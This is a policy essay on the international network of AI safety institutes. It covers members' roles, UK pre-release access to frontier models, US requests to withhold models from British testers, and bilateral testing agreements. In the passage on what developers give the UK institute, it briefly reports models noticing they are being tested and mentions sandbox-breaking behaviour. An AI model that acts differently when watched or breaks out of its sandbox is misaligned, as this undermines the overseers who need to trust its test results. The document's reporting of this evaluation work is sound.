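The host of Kenya's institute is hard to identify because the Network's public lists name only the country. Adan and colleagues report that the institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power. Each of the two later reports lists four Kenyans as authors. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources left Kenya off its published list of governments at the July 2025 Vancouver meeting, although Kenya contributed to the exercise released there.

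Kenya's contribution still grew. In the second exercise, the Kenyan team annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with the simulated tools they required. Of the members other than the two leaders, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Singapore then ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules.

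Adan and colleagues see a problem in this arrangement. They distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computers, money and model access needed to run it. Kenya gained some authority over design but, on the public record, no control of those resources. Kenyan officials might have to ask Singapore if they wanted to repeat the fraud tests on a new model. The study therefore recommends that each member get direct access to models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

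There is a good argument for central testing. If ten institutes run the same prompts with different software and settings, they may measure differences between their laboratories rather than between languages. Australia and Japan reran some tests in the second exercise partly to check for this. Similar reruns could give a member like Kenya practice without making the main results harder to compare. The models in the second exercise were also free to download, so Kenya needed computers and staff time rather than a developer's permission. It is unknown whether Kenya wanted a larger role, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their records cannot show whether it chose this division of labour or had to accept it.

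India, by contrast, has an institute but is not a member. The institute was announced two months after the Network's founding meeting, which may explain why India was not an original member. But the Network still had the same ten members in July 2026, even though they had planned to meet at India's AI summit that February. No Indian institution took part in the third exercise, although it included Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable.

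Indian membership would probably have improved the tests, because the universities and companies that India's institute planned to work with could presumably have checked translations or written Hindi tasks from scratch. But Indian annotators alone would not have fixed an unreliable AI judge. The test leaders chose the judges, and disagreement in Kiswahili was high even though Kenya participated.

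The cases of Kenya and India suggest that membership depends more on diplomacy than on a body's host or technical strength. Kenya joined through an announcement by two American cabinet members, although it had not signed the Seoul statement. India is not a member, although it could bring languages that the Network has already found difficult to test. Its institute's domestic design does not explain its absence, since Canada and France are members and also spread the work over several organisations.

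### When delegates cannot commit their governments

The participants in the Vancouver meeting held very different positions at home, from the head of South Korea's research affiliate to an official in a British ministry. Although each could agree on how to label a borderline answer, none could promise on the spot that their government would restrict a model that failed.

So far the Network has mostly avoided this problem by working on methods. A university researcher can write an annotation guide without a minister's approval, and other members can use it immediately. Members would face the problem if they tried to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments and companies said they would develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Neither the Network's eight points of February 2026 nor the topics of its July guidance include such a threshold.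 Research hosts are at most part of the reason, since delegates from ministries would also have needed political approval for one.

A change in a member's government can affect joint work even if its institute keeps the same host. The United States chaired the founding meeting and helped lead the pilot in November 2024. By February 2025, a month after Donald Trump took office, its recorded role was limited to comments on the cybersecurity analysis. It took no part in the third exercise, although it sent a representative to Vancouver that July. Its institute remained in NIST throughout, so a change of host cannot explain the smaller role. No published explanation connects it to the new administration.

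The UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 is a different test, because the institute coordinates the Network. The move is not publicly known to have disrupted the Network's work. The Network had published no joint exercise in the year before the move, so the pause began while the institute was still in DSIT, and Adan and colleagues found no new exercise by October. Members had meanwhile turned to written guidance. In the Cabinet Office, the institute may find it easier to bring other British departments into the Network's work, but it may have less time for that work when ministers want urgent tests at home.

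Shared software offers some protection against such changes. Inspect and Moonshot are free to use, so partners could keep working with them if the British or Singaporean government lost interest. Partners have already done this with code from the US centre. In July 2025 the British, European and Australian testers used it to run one of their two sets of hacking puzzles, in an exercise that the United States had not joined.

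## Access to unreleased models and confidential findings

The Network's members can exchange software and written guidance freely because these contain no company secrets, whereas findings about unreleased models often contain them. A body that has tested a model early has findings its foreign partners want, but it can help them only if it is allowed to share those findings.

Suppose a British tester discovers that a model due out in two months can break into the software that runs hospital scanners. A colleague in Ottawa would want to know at once. But the developer shared the model in confidence and may not want anyone else to know about the danger before it has added a safeguard. If an intelligence agency supplied the attack method used in the test, only people with security clearance can read the details. The tester's host also has rules on who may give official information to another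 state. The host in Ottawa needs its own rules to protect what it receives, because the British will hesitate to send a document that a journalist could obtain under freedom of information law.

The tester needs all of these permissions, and they come from different people. A university researcher may face fewer official rules, but a developer is less likely to give her the model.

### What developers give the UK institute

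Developers let the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release under voluntary agreements. They also give it versions that the public never gets. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

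The test was a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no planted way in. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI released Astra with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, so testers who had only the public version would probably have learned more about its refusals than about its abilities.

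Developers benefit too, since they get a second opinion from specialists. Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and that it relies partly on external testing to judge the risk. A company in that position has a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it.

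The arrangement covers only some models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee in September that its relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Such a sample is enough to track how fast AI is improving, but it can miss a fault in one company's safeguards. If a developer refuses access, the institute has no legal remedy, whereas the EU AI Office could demand it.

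### Washington asks to go first

The first interruption of 2026 came in June, when a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the directive rare. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought an exemption for Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and reports that officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. The administration restored access after weeks of negotiations.

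In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. All three sources are anonymous, but they include officials of both governments, so the request is well established.

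It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Its head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly been helping to manage the US centre since April. The same office had briefed developers on an executive order that would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. American officials could also test first, because the US centre has its own agreements with both companies.

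The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. The reason is plausible, since a model that finds flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them. The claim of a consistent policy is harder to assess, because De Zoete's letter says the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. American agencies may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been more recent or less strict than the official suggested.

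### What the companies did

Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September. On 9 September Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Enikos, a Greek news site that retold Politico's story, quotes Anthropic as saying it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

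Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, so the link between the request and the missing model is an inference, though a reasonable one, from the timing and the company's wording. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but the other sources name only Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also declined to comment, and none of the sources names a model that it held back.

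The institute could not fully make up for the loss by waiting for the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. British testers could have used Fable to look for flaws in source code, but it would have refused other cyber tasks and much of biology, the two subjects where a government tester has most to add. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, did test the new model for Anthropic, and so had access that an allied government lacked.

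### The reversal and what followed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news without comment from Trump's representatives or either company. The British government confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. Stan reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But he told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

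Both companies have since given the institute unreleased models. In November Anthropic named it as one of three outside organisations that had tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, and the institute later tested GPT-6.2 Astra. This is good evidence that access resumed, but it does not show whether American agencies still test first in practice.

The institute's host seems to have mattered little, since senior politicians took up the issue of access under both hosts. In June, when the institute was still in DSIT, Downing Street lobbied for British access. In the autumn, when the institute was in the Cabinet Office, the Telegraph credited Narayan with lobbying for the reversal. The autumn effort ended better, but Britain was then asking for access for one testing body rather than for all its users.

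The two episodes also suggest that a developer may need the US government's permission to give the UK institute access, even though it is free to refuse. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that developers would need government approval for the lists of partners who receive their most powerful cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called companies' participation voluntary. But Anthropic had just lost weeks of sales of two models, so it had reason to doubt that government requests were optional.

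### Three agreements between governments

Britain has separate agreements on AI testing with the United States, Australia and Canada. Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo signed the American memorandum in April 2024. Narayan signed the Australian one in Canberra on 25 May 2026 with Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister. Britain and Canada began their partnership in 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan confirmed that access to American models would continue.

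| | US–UK, 2024 | UK–Australia, 2026 | UK–Canada, renewed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Capabilities, risks and technical research | Capabilities, emerging risks and research findings | Capabilities, risks and methods, with intelligence channels for sensitive reports |
| Testing | At least one joint test of a publicly available model | Joint work on best practice | Coordinated evaluations, to be explored |
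| Staff | Exchanges to be explored | Exchanges possible | Exchanges to be explored |
| Standards | A common approach to testing | International best practice | Compatible security standards |

All three go further, at least on paper, than the Network, whose members mostly share methods that they then publish. Under a two-country agreement, one institute can tell another about a result it does not plan to publish, or warn it that a certain danger has grown. Staff exchanges could go further still. An Australian evaluator who spent six months in London could watch a confidential test and learn how to run one without taking any of the data home. She would need clearance and the developer's agreement to her presence.

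The American memorandum produced the clearest result, the sharing of British findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But two years later, the White House asked companies to withhold models from the British despite the memorandum, which is a statement of intent between governments and does not include the developers as parties.

When DSIT announced the Australian agreement, it described work similar to the Network's, plus staff exchanges and shared research on new risks. The Australian institute has little money and a small testing team, so learning early what British testers have found may be more useful to it than any joint project.

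The Canadian agreement is the only one of the three whose announcement mentions intelligence. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two countries will share information "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for decades. Their channels use secure networks, vetted readers and a convention that recipients do not pass on a secret without the supplier's consent.

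For the hospital scanner, this would solve the problem of the secret attack method, but the institute would still be bound by its promise of confidentiality to the developer, even if a British official sent the finding over a secure line. None of the announcements says that a partner will receive an unreleased model, or explains what happens when a developer objects to sharing a result.

### Do security ties help allies at everyone else's expense?

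Security agencies already exchange secrets with trusted counterparts, so an AI safety body that works closely with them should be able to share more information with a few allies. It might also be less open with everyone else, because these agencies disclose little of what they know.

The Canadian agreement weakly supports the first half of this claim. Canada's institute is led by the industry department and isn't particularly close to intelligence, yet it will have a channel for secret British findings because Canada belongs to the alliance. Australia also belongs, and its institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, but the announcement of its agreement mentions no such channel. The difference may come from the UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office between the two agreements, from the summer's security incidents, or merely from how officials wrote the press releases. Australian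 and British agencies can use the existing channels in any case.

The American request is strong evidence against the first half. It came from an office that deals with national cybersecurity, and it sought to delay access for one of the country's closest allies. Security officials protect their own country's systems first, and when a new model threatens those systems, they may see sharing it as a risk, even with an ally. Being close to such officials gives a body better means of sharing secrets, but it doesn't make the body's government more willing to share them.

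Britain and the United States provide contrasting evidence on confidential findings. The UK institute published the Zero Energy results openly, although it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The centre helped the findings reach more people by publicly warning that some British business networks could now be at risk and telling organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

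But the results came out two weeks after OpenAI released the model, and the prime minister saw them before the public did. Foreign governments without a private channel therefore learned of the danger when the model was already on sale. Outsiders also cannot count the findings that the institute never publishes. The British record is evidence that a body with security ties can be open about its general results, but it is weaker evidence of openness about sensitive details.

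In the United States, disclosure shrank as the security side of government gained influence. According to Transformer, the US centre stopped publishing its assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* reported that month, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the centre's ability to share findings with the public was in doubt. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and only selected companies would see it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Without the framework, a foreign institute cannot tell whether an American review covered the dangers the institute worries about or whether it needs to repeat the tests.

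Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Her argument has merit, but the US centre was already in a civilian agency when it reportedly stopped publishing its assessments. A civilian agency would need a legal duty to publish, or at least a right to, before Trahan could rely on it for that openness.

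### What remains for universities and research institutes

AI safety bodies in universities and research institutes are poorly suited to receiving confidential information, because their researchers want to publish and often lack security clearance. Canada's institute includes both government and academic researchers. The National Research Council, which does government-directed work on national security, could plausibly receive a sensitive British report. The academics CIFAR funds probably could not, even if one of them knew best how to fix the fault the report described.

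These bodies can still test models that anyone can download, without the developer's permission, and can remove the safeguards themselves. A typical run of the Zero Energy test costs $168, so a small institute could afford to repeat it many times. Building a network like the one used in the test would be harder, since it took the much larger UK institute five months. If the UK institute shared a version of its network with trusted researchers, they could check the result on open models and look for errors in the test.

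Research hosts can also study the versions of models that people use. These tests can show whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in Telugu as reliably as in English, which a test with the safeguards switched off cannot. Singapore's institute has led this kind of work without relying on secret information, and any government can use the results. However, a fault that testers find after release has already reached the public.

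A government that wants both kinds of work can divide them between two bodies, as France could with ANSSI and Inria. Japan instead plans to use security clearances at its one institute, which could make the institute a more useful partner for Britain or the United States.
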